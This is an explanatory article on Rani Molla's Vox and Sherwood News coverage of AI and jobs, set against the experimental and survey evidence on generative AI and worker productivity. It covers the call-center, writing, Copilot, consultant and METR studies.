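# Rani Molla's coverage of evidence on generative AI and worker productivity

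## Molla's reporting on AI at work for Vox in 2023

Rani Molla is a business and technology journalist who specializes in data journalism. She covered the future of work for the news site Vox and later joined Sherwood News. According to a speaker biography from Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers, she was previously a visual reporter at the Wall Street Journal, a data columnist at Bloomberg Gadfly, and a senior data reporter at Recode, a technology site that became part of Vox. By 2023 she was a senior correspondent at Vox, writing about the failed return to the office, the union drive at Starbucks, burnout and bad bosses. She covered AI as another development affecting workers. In the summer of 2023, two of the ten latest pieces on her Vox author page were about AI, and most of the others were about strikes, housing, meeting hours and remote work.

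Three of Molla's 2023 articles deal with AI and work: one in March on cover letters, one in June on tech workers recasting themselves as AI experts, and one in July on companies hiring a "head of AI". All three are about the job market. Whether AI makes people better or faster at their jobs is a separate question, and it isn't obvious how much this kind of reporting bears on it.

### Four kinds of evidence

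Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *Adapting to AI 101*, the sociologist Cohen (2023) judged that its output was quickly approaching that of a skilled analyst or communicator, a view that roughly reflected the mood that year. An AI assistant is a generative AI tool that drafts or suggests work for a person to use, edit or ignore. Productivity means output per unit of working time. A support agent who resolves twelve customer issues in a shift instead of the usual ten is 20 percent more productive, as long as the shift is no longer and the answers are no worse.

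News stories about AI at work tend to run together four kinds of evidence, and only one of them bears directly on productivity.

Adoption is how many people or firms use a tool. In January 2023 Fishbowl, a social platform owned by the employer-review site Glassdoor, surveyed nearly 4,500 professionals. ThinkAdvisor's *Almost 30% of Office Workers Say They've Tried ChatGPT* (2023) reported that almost 30 percent had already used ChatGPT or another AI program in their work. The Daily Herald's *American workers are skeptical AI will help them on the job* reported a Pew Research Center finding that, more than two years after ChatGPT's debut, about 80 percent of Americans generally did not use AI at work. Fishbowl asked professionals, some of them at Amazon and Google, whether they had ever tried it, which helps explain why its earlier survey found higher use. Adoption figures depend heavily on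 who is asked and how. Even a perfect adoption figure would only count users, including those who tried the tool once and found it useless.

Job postings and pay show that employers want AI skills, or at least that they advertise for them. Employers may want these skills because they are useful, because they are expected to be useful, or because competitors are hiring for them.

A self-reported gain is a worker's own estimate of the time or output that AI adds. It concerns the right quantity, but workers cannot observe how long the same task would have taken without the tool. A measured gain is a difference in recorded output or time between comparable workers with and without AI. Taylor (2023), in *A Fortune 500 firm paired workers with ChatGPT-like A.I. tools*, reported one such gain in April, a 14 percent productivity boost, and Winn (2023), in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity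 for some writing tasks*, described another, a 40 percent cut in the time that set writing tasks took.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys on chatbot use in Denmark to official labor market records. Most employers in the exposed occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported productivity benefits. But when the economists compared changes in earnings and recorded hours across workers and workplaces with more and less exposure, they found no effect on either. Earnings and hours do not measure output, so the result does not prove the workers wrong. They may have done more in the same hours for the same pay. Still, a journalist who had only the surveys would have told a much more dramatic story than one who had only the payroll records.

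### Cover letters

The March article is about job seekers who let ChatGPT write their cover letters. Low (2023), a management consultant who reposts business journalism on a blog, reprinted it with a credit to Molla at Recode. The article's main statistic measures adoption. In an online survey by Resume Builder, nearly half of current and recent job seekers said they were using ChatGPT for résumés or cover letters. Low's summary above the text rounds this up to "half".

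Resume Builder, which the article identifies as a job-service site, has a commercial interest in people thinking about how they write their applications. The article doesn't give the survey's sample size or say how the site found its respondents. A Harris Poll survey for Fortune (2023), run a couple of months later, offers a partial check. In one group, 61 percent said they were using AI in their job search, mostly to practice interview questions. That group was about a third of the nearly 4,000 employees polled, presumably the ones looking for work. If so, AI users made up roughly a fifth of everyone in the poll, and fewer still used it for cover letters. In both surveys, AI use was common among job seekers, but the results can't establish much beyond that.

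Molla is more careful about whether cover letters matter. She writes that it is unclear how often employers ask for them, and she reports conflicting estimates instead of picking one to suit an argument. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management thought that "most" professional jobs still asked for one. Recruiters put the share at 10 or 20 percent. On the job-listings site Indeed, 2 percent of listings mentioned a cover letter, though that data included jobs that traditionally don't require one, which lowers the figure.

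The rest of the article's evidence is testimony and one small trial, in which Molla gave ChatGPT a very basic prompt and called the resulting cover letter "not terrible". Grace, a land-use planner, gave it a job description and a few qualifications, quickly edited the result and got the job. Grace thought the employer had probably just looked at the résumé, and did not credit ChatGPT. Alonso estimated that two-thirds of hiring managers only check that a letter is there. Some of the other sources had a stake in the subject. James Shea had advised clients on using ChatGPT, and Austin Belcak, who founded a job-coaching site, had made a video on writing cover letters with it.

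The article describes a plausible time saving on a document that may go unread. This is a problem for any measure of productivity that counts pieces of work. An applicant who writes five letters in the time one used to take has quintupled output by such a measure, but if nobody reads the letters, the gain is worth very little to anyone except the applicant.

AI-written cover letters could even do some harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the economists Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye later analyzed more than 5 million cover letters from the jobs site Freelancer.com. A well-tailored letter used to be informative because it took hours to write, and only strong, interested candidates would go to the trouble. Once anyone could produce one in minutes, employers could learn much less from it about who was a good fit. This evidence suggests that, on that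 site at least, the letters had been useful to employers until AI could write them, whereas Molla's sources had mostly said they were already worthless.

The spring 2023 story "AI is flooding the workplace, and workers love it" should not be listed as Molla's work. The software developer Willison (2023) linked to it in *10th April 2023* because it mentioned a pottery project he had helped with, but he names neither an author nor an outlet, and nothing else connects the story to Molla.

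### The AI expert as a brand

In June, Molla moved from the tools job applicants use to how they describe themselves, in "Scared tech workers are scrambling to reinvent themselves as AI experts". Low (2023) reposted the text under the altered headline *Why Worried Tech Workers Rebranding Themselves As "AI Experts"*. Molla argues that tech workers faced layoffs and flat pay while money kept flowing into AI, so people in related jobs were trying to move to where the good jobs were. This article uses the most data of the three, and Molla gives the source of every number.

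| Figure in the June article | Supplier | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million postings seeking AI-related skills in the year to May 31, 2023, more than double the year before | Salary.com | Salary site |
| 27 percent higher average pay for people with AI skills than for typical tech workers | Payscale | Compensation software |
| Median salary of $243,500 for AI engineers, against $166,750 for other engineers | Levels.fyi | Compares tech careers and helps candidates negotiate offers |
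| Pay up 4 percent since January for senior engineers in AI, flat for senior engineers overall | Comprehensive.io | Tracks pay at more than 3,000 tech companies |
| 30 percent of one month's new business related to AI, a fivefold jump | A.Team | Connects tech workers with companies that want to hire them |

Every supplier in the table works in pay or recruitment, so none of them was trying to find out whether AI skills made anyone more productive. Most of them gain when workers and employers believe that the market is moving fast, but that doesn't make their numbers false. Salary.com, for example, has no obvious way to profit from miscounting job postings.

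The article also gives its pay figures too little scrutiny. The Levels.fyi medians imply a gap of 46 percent, far above Payscale's 27 percent. These figures need not conflict, since Levels.fyi compares medians for two groups of engineers and Payscale compares averages with "typical" tech workers. But neither, as the article presents it, adjusts for seniority, education or employer. AI engineers in 2023 built machine-learning systems and often had advanced degrees, so some of their premium would have existed without any boom. The Comprehensive.io figure is probably the best in the table because it compares senior engineers with other senior engineers. It shows a 4 percent rise over a few months, much less than the "bonanza" that Zuhayeer Musa, a co-founder of Levels.fyi, described to Molla.

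Another problem with counting postings is that a job's description can change when the job does not. In the article's opening example, Zac Brown, a 28-year-old software engineer, had worked on AI in earlier jobs but had left it off his résumé. Employers showed less interest than he was used to, and he learned to "highlight the AI that you've got". His skills were the same, but he described them differently. Employers can do the same in their advertisements, and Eddiana Rosen, a technical recruiter, told Molla that listings were putting more emphasis on software engineers with a background in AI. Some of the doubling in postings must therefore be new wording on old jobs. It is impossible to tell how much from a total of 1.1 million, especially without the number of all postings for comparison.

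The other workers in the article describe hopes. Taylor, a software developer in North Carolina, planned to moonlight at a friend's AI startup because it would help in the current job or in getting the next one. Nitin Pathak, a data scientist at Microsoft, had taken a six-month course to perform better and said it helped in choosing models for different business situations. That gain is self-reported and came from training in AI, not from using an AI assistant. Nobody gives a figure for output or time saved. The article doesn't mention the call-center result, which had been public for two months, but Molla had little reason to include it, since her subject was the market for specialists.

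Molla notes that fluency in AI doesn't guarantee job security. Meta laid off Alexander Whedon even though he was an AI specialist, though he says he now earns more as a freelancer. She also writes that the spread of AI will depend largely on how profitable its business uses turn out to be, which nobody knew in mid-2023. Her weakest claim is that tech workers were already losing jobs to AI, for which she gives neither a number nor an example of a worker whom AI had replaced.

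The pattern Molla described lasted. Axios' *The dimming job market's bright spot* (2025) reported that mentions of AI skills in job postings rose 16 percent in three months in late 2025, while overall tech hiring was down 27 percent on the year. The figures were from ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, so more than two years later the evidence on demand still came from firms in the hiring business.

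### Heads of AI

"The hottest new job is 'head of AI' and nobody knows what they do" followed in July. It covers the rush by large American companies to appoint executives for AI, a role that was still poorly defined, judging by the headline. It includes Conor Grennan, a dean at New York University's business school who had added the title of head of generative AI. In the passage reproduced in NYU Stern's *Dean of Students Conor Grennan interview*, Grennan likens the post to a chief productivity officer, someone who pushes students, professors and administrators to use AI and become more efficient. The passage presents productivity as the purpose of the job but has no figures on whether anyone at the university got more done.

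Molla took the number of such jobs from LinkedIn, which counts the titles people list on their profiles. These counts are the closest thing in the article to a measurement, but they measure only titles. LinkedIn's own November 2023 report found that "Head of AI" positions had tripled in five years but had grown by only 13 percent since December 2022, according to WorkLife's *With the rise of the chief AI officer, it's time to examine*. If 100 such positions had grown to 300, about 265 would already have existed in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so more than four-fifths of the increase came before the excitement that made the job "hot".

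Molla also relied on estimates from Peter Krensky, an analyst at Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies that buy technology. Krensky forecast that the share of large companies with dedicated AI leadership would reach about 80 percent. The only later figure for comparison is a rough one from the newsletter stormking. It cites a survey of chief executives, without naming it, in which 76 percent of organizations had a chief AI officer, up from 26 percent a year earlier. If that is right, Krensky correctly predicted that the share would rise.

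Dan O'Connell, who was chief AI officer at the communications company Dialpad, called the job transitional in Tech Brew's *This chief AI officer says the job is more of a temporary gig* (2024) because he thought AI would soon be too widespread for one executive to be responsible for. The title has survived so far. The Next Web's *The seven new job titles that AI created* describes a growing class of senior officers whose whole job is to make sure the rest of the company uses AI, which is nearly what Grennan was doing in 2023. These executives will probably increase AI use, but it is still unclear whether the work gets better or faster as a result.

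Only Coca-Cola's contribution to the article comes close to answering that. The company told Molla that generative AI had helped it make a commercial faster. Time saved on a real piece of work is the right kind of measure, unlike the pay figures in the June tables. But Coca-Cola made the commercial only once, so the time it would have taken without AI is the company's own guess, and a company that has publicly committed itself to the technology has a reason to guess high. To measure the gain, Coca-Cola would have had to time a number of similar commercials, some made with AI and some without, and check that the results were equally good. The claim therefore belongs with the self-reported gains, although it comes from a firm rather than a worker.

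Molla relies mostly on Krensky to address the hype. Krensky called AI the biggest deal of the decade and also "ridiculously overhyped", which is consistent if the first judgment is about the next ten years and the second is about what executives expected in the summer of 2023. The article ends by predicting that the effects will take years to arrive. That forecast has no more measurement behind it than the enthusiasm does, but it keeps readers from taking a wave of appointments as proof that the technology was already producing benefits. It is a little awkward that Krensky, the article's main source of caution, also forecast how many more appointments there would be and works for a company that advises executives on AI.

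## The first experiments with AI assistants and who gained most

Researchers had published measured productivity gains in customer support, professional writing and programming before Coca-Cola told Molla about making a commercial faster with AI. A study of management consultants followed in September 2023, after all three of Molla's Vox articles on AI and jobs had appeared. A search found no articles by Molla on any of these four studies.

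### A staggered rollout at a call center

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed customer support agents at a Fortune 500 company that makes business software. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions from American small-business owners by text chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. An AI assistant monitored the chat and suggested replies and help pages. The company introduced the tool mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT came out, although Taylor's headline likened it to ChatGPT.

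The company couldn't give the tool to everyone at once. Two employees of its supplier ran all the training sessions, and the contract capped the number of users. Managers also tried to send members of the same team to training at different times so that customers wouldn't face long waits. The share of active agents on an average team who had the tool rose from about 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent by January 2021.

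Because the rollout was staggered, some agents had the tool while others doing the same job in the same month did not, and chats went to whoever was available. The economists took the change in each agent's output after the tool arrived and subtracted the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. Comparing agents with their own past removes lasting differences in ability, and the subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected everybody at once, such as tax season.

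Without those steps, the study would have greatly overstated the tool's benefit. Agents using it resolved 2.5 issues an hour, nearly 50 percent more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, and agents get faster with practice anyway. After adjusting for both, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.30 issues an hour, or 15 percent.

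That figure comes from their November 2024 revision, which covers 5,172 agents. In the 2023 version, the one journalists had at the time, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 5,179 agents and found the average gain of 14 percent that Taylor reported, with 34 percent for novices. The revision also breaks the average gain into its parts:

| Measure | Before the AI assistant | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
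| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | Up 0.30 |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | Down 3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | Up 0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82 percent | Up 1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 percent | No meaningful change |

So the average agent got faster, partly by handling more chats at the same time, and the quality of the work held steady.

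The study's weak point is that managers decided when each agent trained. If they chose agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would overstate the tool's effect. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using the date each agent's team began, which depends less on any one person, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour. They also looked at a pilot from August 2020 in which the company randomly chose about half of some 50 agents to get the tool. The gains were similar, but the records didn't identify the control group, so the economists had to compare the 22 agents who got the tool with other colleagues. That loses most of the benefit of randomizing. Still, the estimated 15 percent gain looks solid for this company.

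### Passing on the habits of the best agents

Few agents gained 15 percent. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Similarly, agents with less than a month on the job gained 0.7 issues an hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. A tool that helps weaker or newer workers more than stronger or experienced ones narrows the skill gap. Earlier waves of computers had mostly widened it by favoring skilled workers.

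Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the result by how the supplier trained the model. The supplier used past chats and records of how each one turned out, and flagged those handled by the company's top performers. Good agents, for example, often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend half an hour solving the wrong problem. Such habits are hard to write down as rules, but a model can learn them from thousands of examples and suggest them to newcomers. Top agents get little from the same suggestions because they would have typed roughly the same thing anyway.

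Software outages provide the best test of this explanation. When the assistant stopped working and agents had nothing to copy, those who had been using it still did better than before they got it, so they had apparently learned something. The effect was larger for agents who had used it longer and followed it more closely. Weaker agents' chats also came to resemble those of stronger agents. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

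Agents who followed the most suggestions gained close to 25 percent in productivity, compared with 10 percent for those who followed the fewest. This is weaker evidence, because the agents who chose to follow the tool's suggestions may have been the ones it suited best.

In the revised paper, the most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats when they had the AI assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The assistant's suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have accepted a ready-made reply instead of thinking of a better one. The economists point out that this could eventually hurt everyone, because the supplier uses top agents' chats to keep training the model.

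### Why a narrower gap settles nothing about pay

The headline average gain of 14 percent can come entirely from a 34 percent gain among half of the workforce. Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice resolves 2 issues an hour and an expert resolves 3. The assistant raises the novice's output by 34 percent, to 2.68, and does not change the expert's. The pair's average rises from 2.5 to 2.84, or about 14 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 1 issue an hour to 0.32.

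That calculation doesn't include wages. Managers at the company estimated that bonuses, mostly for hitting targets on speed and resolution, made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay. A faster novice would therefore earn more, at least until the company raised the targets. The company could also decide that experience is no longer worth much extra pay and cut what it offers experts. Either change would narrow the pay gap between the two agents, but only the first would raise anyone's pay.

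The effect on hiring is just as unclear. A thousand of these pairs used to resolve 5,000 issues an hour, and with the assistant 880 pairs could resolve as many. If customers have no more problems than before, the company needs 240 fewer agents. It might instead hire more novices, since each one is now worth more to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, the company's demand for labor or the skills of the people it hired. They found that fewer agents left, mainly because newer ones stayed, but that is little evidence of how many the company would want in the long run. Danielle Li, one of the three economists, told MIT Sloan that it wasn't clear who benefits from the gains or whether agents get paid more when they perform better.

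### Writing with ChatGPT

Stanford HAI (2023), the university's AI research institute, summarized the call-center study under a headline to the effect that generative AI makes you more productive only if you aren't already great at your job. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one company, and it doesn't hold for the writing experiment in Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

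Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it on the second. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor that was of little use for these tasks, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and participants earned bonuses for good grades.

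The control group took an average of 27 minutes to do the second task. The group with ChatGPT took about 11 minutes less, which is the 40 percent cut that Winn described, and the quality of its work was 18 percent higher. If anything, these figures understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people who were free to use it didn't, and 10 to 20 percent of the control group used it anyway.

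Here the skill gap narrowed in quality but not in speed. People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well kept their high grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so the best writers also became more productive, contrary to the Stanford headline. In the control group, grades on the first and second tasks had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With ChatGPT the correlation fell to 0.14, so how well somebody wrote unaided was a poor predictor of their grade with it.

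The reason seems less encouraging than at the call center. Most participants handed in roughly what ChatGPT had written. A third said they hadn't edited it at all, and those who did edit spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in the text. Their grades were no better than those for raw ChatGPT output. People who submit nearly the same text will get similar grades whatever their ability, so the weaker writers' output improved, but there was no sign that they had become better writers. A support agent who has learned from the assistant is worth more to an employer even without it, which is harder to say of someone who pastes in ChatGPT's text. Noy and Zhang leave open whether their results point to ChatGPT helping such workers or replacing them.

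The experiment's main limit is that nobody fact-checked the writing. The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose, which suited ChatGPT, and Noy and Zhang judged that exhaustive fact-checking would have exceeded their budget for graders. Shakked Noy told MIT News that the speed benefits might be smaller in real work, where people have to check facts and write the prompts. A survey two weeks later partly supported this. Participants who were using ChatGPT in their own jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products.

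### Programming with Copilot

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran the smallest of the four studies, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, and found the biggest time saving. They hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. They randomly chose 45 who could use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code while the programmer works. The other 50 could use anything else they liked, including internet search. The researchers timed each programmer until the program passed 12 automatic tests.

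Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8 percent. With so few people, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Copilot went on general release right after the experiment ended. They had an obvious interest in a good result, but random assignment and automatic timing limited their ability to influence it.

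The percentages from these studies must be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. A programmer who needs 71 minutes instead of 161 takes 55.8 percent less time and so can finish 2.26 times as many programs in the same period, a productivity gain of 126 percent. The 40 percent time saving in the writing experiment works out to about 67 percent more tasks per hour. The call center's 14 percent was already a figure for output per hour, so the gap between the call center and the two experiments is wider after conversion.

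The choice of task probably explains much of this. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that researchers design the tasks in such experiments, and that the AI can often do them with little or no human help (EIG 2024). Support agents, by contrast, had to deal with whatever customers brought them.

EIG also writes that Copilot users worked faster with no loss of quality, but Peng and colleagues say they did not study the quality of the code. A program that passes 12 tests does what those tests check for, but it might still be insecure or very hard to maintain.

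The evidence on who gained most is limited. Each extra year of experience was associated with a time saving about eight minutes smaller, which fits the idea that beginners benefit more. But if experience made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 6 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. Programmers who spent more hours a day coding also gained more, a statistically stronger result that is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that novices benefit most. The participants had six years of experience on average, so the paper's suggestion that Copilot could help people move into software careers is mostly speculation.

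The survey at the end is more convincing, and it casts doubt on self-reported gains. Programmers who had used Copilot estimated on average that it had made them 35 percent more productive, far less than the measured gain. The control group watched a one-minute demonstration and guessed how much Copilot would have helped them, and their average was also 35 percent. Using the tool doesn't seem to have made programmers better at judging how much time it saved.

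### When the AI is wrong

These three studies gave the AI work it was fairly good at. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, also included a task it was bad at. They ran their experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consulting staff according to One Useful Thing, the newsletter of co-author Ethan Mollick. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

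On tasks inside the boundary, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, completed 12.2 percent more tasks than consultants without it, worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. Less skilled consultants accounted for most of the improvement, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' review of the early studies, so the skill gap narrowed here too.

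On the task outside the boundary, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those working alone. As a hypothetical example, if 80 out of 100 consultants had solved it alone, only 61 would have solved it with GPT-4.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author, told MIT Sloan that the boundary was not obvious even to highly skilled workers. A support agent who sends a bad suggestion usually finds out within minutes, because the customer's software still doesn't work, but a consultant who gives a client bad advice may not find out for months. Such mistakes would also be easy to miss in a study that counted only finished reports, since a wrong recommendation takes no longer to write than a right one.

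The consultants were working on exercises set by researchers, not for clients, and the experiment can't show how often real consulting work falls outside the boundary. The result is also specific to GPT-4. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal only in March 2026, when much stronger models were available. Some of them can probably solve the task that the consultants struggled with in 2023, but a firm using them would still have to find out which of its own tasks they get wrong.

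## Later studies and Molla's work at Sherwood News, 2024 to 2026

Vox laid Molla off sometime between July 2023, when the article on heads of AI came out, and the spring of 2024. The trade site Talking Biz News reported the layoff in Roush's *Senior correspondent Molla among the layoffs at Vox* and her hiring by Sherwood News in Roush's *Molla, formerly of Vox, hired by Sherwood*. Sherwood News launched in April 2024 and belongs to Robinhood, the stock-trading platform. According to Axios' *Robinhood launches site for new media arm* (2024), Robinhood wanted the site to earn its own revenue, at first from ads. The site's editor-in-chief, Joshua Topolsky, said it was editorially independent and its journalists could cover Robinhood as long as they disclosed the connection.

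Molla stayed at Sherwood for about two years. In June 2026 Robinhood laid off a tenth of its staff, roughly 290 people, and Roush (2026) reported in *Molla among the Sherwood layoffs* that she was one of them. A Robinhood spokesperson told InvestmentNews that Sherwood would focus on its newsletters and on breaking news inside the Robinhood app (*Robinhood cuts Sherwood News staff in app content push*, 2026).

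### Three sentences on entry-level jobs

At Sherwood, Molla covered technology more broadly than at Vox. Her three-sentence item on AI and entry-level jobs is headlined "-13%". Molla reports a Stanford finding that employment fell 13 percent among entry-level workers in the fields most exposed to AI, such as software development, customer service and accounting, while it held steady or rose for more experienced workers in those fields. She adds that AI is making some entry-level tasks unnecessary and contributing to the highest unemployment rate for new graduates in nearly four decades.

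The item leaves out the word "relative." The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 percent *relative* decline in employment for early-career workers, as Fortune (2025) reported that August. A relative decline compares one group with another. For example, if young people's employment grew from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to about 96 in exposed jobs, the relative decline would be 13 percent, but their employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by only about 4 percent. Molla's last sentence also goes further than the finding, since a fall in certain occupations doesn't establish how much AI adds to unemployment among graduates generally.

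Still, this is better evidence than Molla had in June 2023, when she wrote that tech workers were already losing jobs to AI and gave no number. Unlike the "head of AI" article, the item includes no skeptic, but its three sentences leave little room for one. The item is too little to show that her treatment of hype had changed.

Other Sherwood coverage, which can't be attributed to Molla, was often skeptical of AI. *Census data shows drop in large companies using AI* reported that adoption among firms with more than 250 employees fell from 15 percent in June 2025 to 9 percent in August. According to the article, the drop might be partly seasonal.

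### Thirteen minutes a day

The first experiments mostly timed people on single tasks. Later researchers tried to measure the share of a whole working week that AI saves, which is usually much smaller.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software, with more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, but they relied on records of what people did in the software rather than workers' estimates of their time. In the second half of the trial, workers who used Copilot spent about two hours a week less on email. The researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did.

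Two hours is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, a worthwhile saving, but the trial can't establish that the extra time led to more output. A worker can also cut back on email without asking anyone, while shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, when the tools were chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their working time, or about 13 minutes a day by Reworked's conversion. Ivanova (2025), in *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces*, highlighted that there was no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation. The estimates ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1 percent.

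These numbers are much smaller than the 40 percent time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, but they are compatible with it. If ChatGPT cuts the time for a task by 40 percent, and such tasks fill 7 percent of somebody's day, the saving over the whole day is 2.8 percent. It also isn't very surprising that pay didn't rise. Even if employers had passed on the entire saving, earnings would have gone up by less than 3 percent, and few employers would do that within two years.

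Humlum told Reworked that AI use varied hugely within workplaces, depending partly on whether employers expected it. Another commentator in Reworked thought the same technology would cause more visible upheaval in the United States, especially where managers treat AI as a way to cut costs. So although Denmark's very complete records make it a good place to measure pay, it is a less reliable guide to what American firms will do.

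### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the trial that did most to discredit self-reported gains. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers and gave them 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

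Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. They had actually taken 19 percent longer with it, as Willison noted in his account of the trial.

Programmers can also underestimate their gains from AI, as they did by a wide margin in Peng and colleagues' Copilot experiment. Because the error can go either way, there is no standard adjustment for self-reports, which makes them hard to correct.

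Willison attributed the slowdown to AI tools taking much longer to learn than people expect. Another likely reason is that these programmers knew their own code extremely well, so the assistant could add little. The best agents in the call-center study gained little for a similar reason. Sixteen people working on large, familiar projects are a poor sample of programmers in general, and METR's result is very weak evidence about beginners or people starting new programs.

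METR's first trial is also out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that programmers who had returned from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI. New recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The bigger problem was that some programmers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the remaining ones would understate the gain. Dubach concludes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that METR's later estimates can't reliably establish how much programmers gain now. Since then, programmers have increasingly handed whole tasks to AI agents, and a trial of an assistant that suggests code as they type can't measure how much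 time that saves.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean more software reaches users. MIT Sloan's *Productivity* page describes a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code than those without it but didn't release as much new software. Dubach blames requirements, review and testing, which still take people's time. If a team can review ten changes a day and its programmers start producing fifteen, it will still release ten, and the review backlog will grow.

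### Seven hours a week

Scientists reported a similar backlog. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. AI can propose an experiment in seconds, but people still have to do the lab work, such as growing cells. About 41 percent of respondents said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said that it had shrunk.

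Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, about six times the share that Danish workers reported two years earlier. Better tools and the kind of work probably account for some of the difference. Neither survey checked people's estimates against measured time, so it is impossible to say how much of the rest is wishful thinking. The researchers behind the science survey came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, and the first two have products to sell. That makes their finding about the backlog more believable, because it does little to promote those products.

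Governments have also used self-reported figures. Sherwood News ran an item on British government workers who, by their own estimates, saved about two weeks a year using AI.

Executives are no more consistent than their staff. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 of them for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly limited to paying for subscriptions. The executives reported larger productivity gains than the economists could measure. The economists attribute the gap to the time revenue takes to arrive, though optimism alone would also produce it.

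In *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, Tangermann (2026) covered a gloomier survey, in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment and almost as many said it had not affected productivity. The headline omits this distinction. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. If one firm in ten gained 20 percent and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 2 percent, yet nine executives in ten would report no gain.

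### Fewer openings for beginners

Brynjolfsson co-wrote the call-center study and led the Stanford study that Molla reported on, and the two studies' findings seem at first to conflict. In the call center, AI helped the newest agents most and narrowed the skill gap. The Stanford economists used records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States, and found that employment had fallen in relative terms for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, including customer service.

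The studies measure different things. The call-center economists compared agents who already had jobs, with and without the tool, so their comparison leaves out people the company never hired. Suppose three junior employees each prepare 10 reports a day, and an AI assistant raises this to 15. Two juniors can now prepare the 30 reports the firm needs, so when one leaves, the manager doesn't advertise the job. A study of the remaining two would correctly show a 50 percent gain, and a study of payrolls would correctly show that a third of the junior jobs had disappeared.

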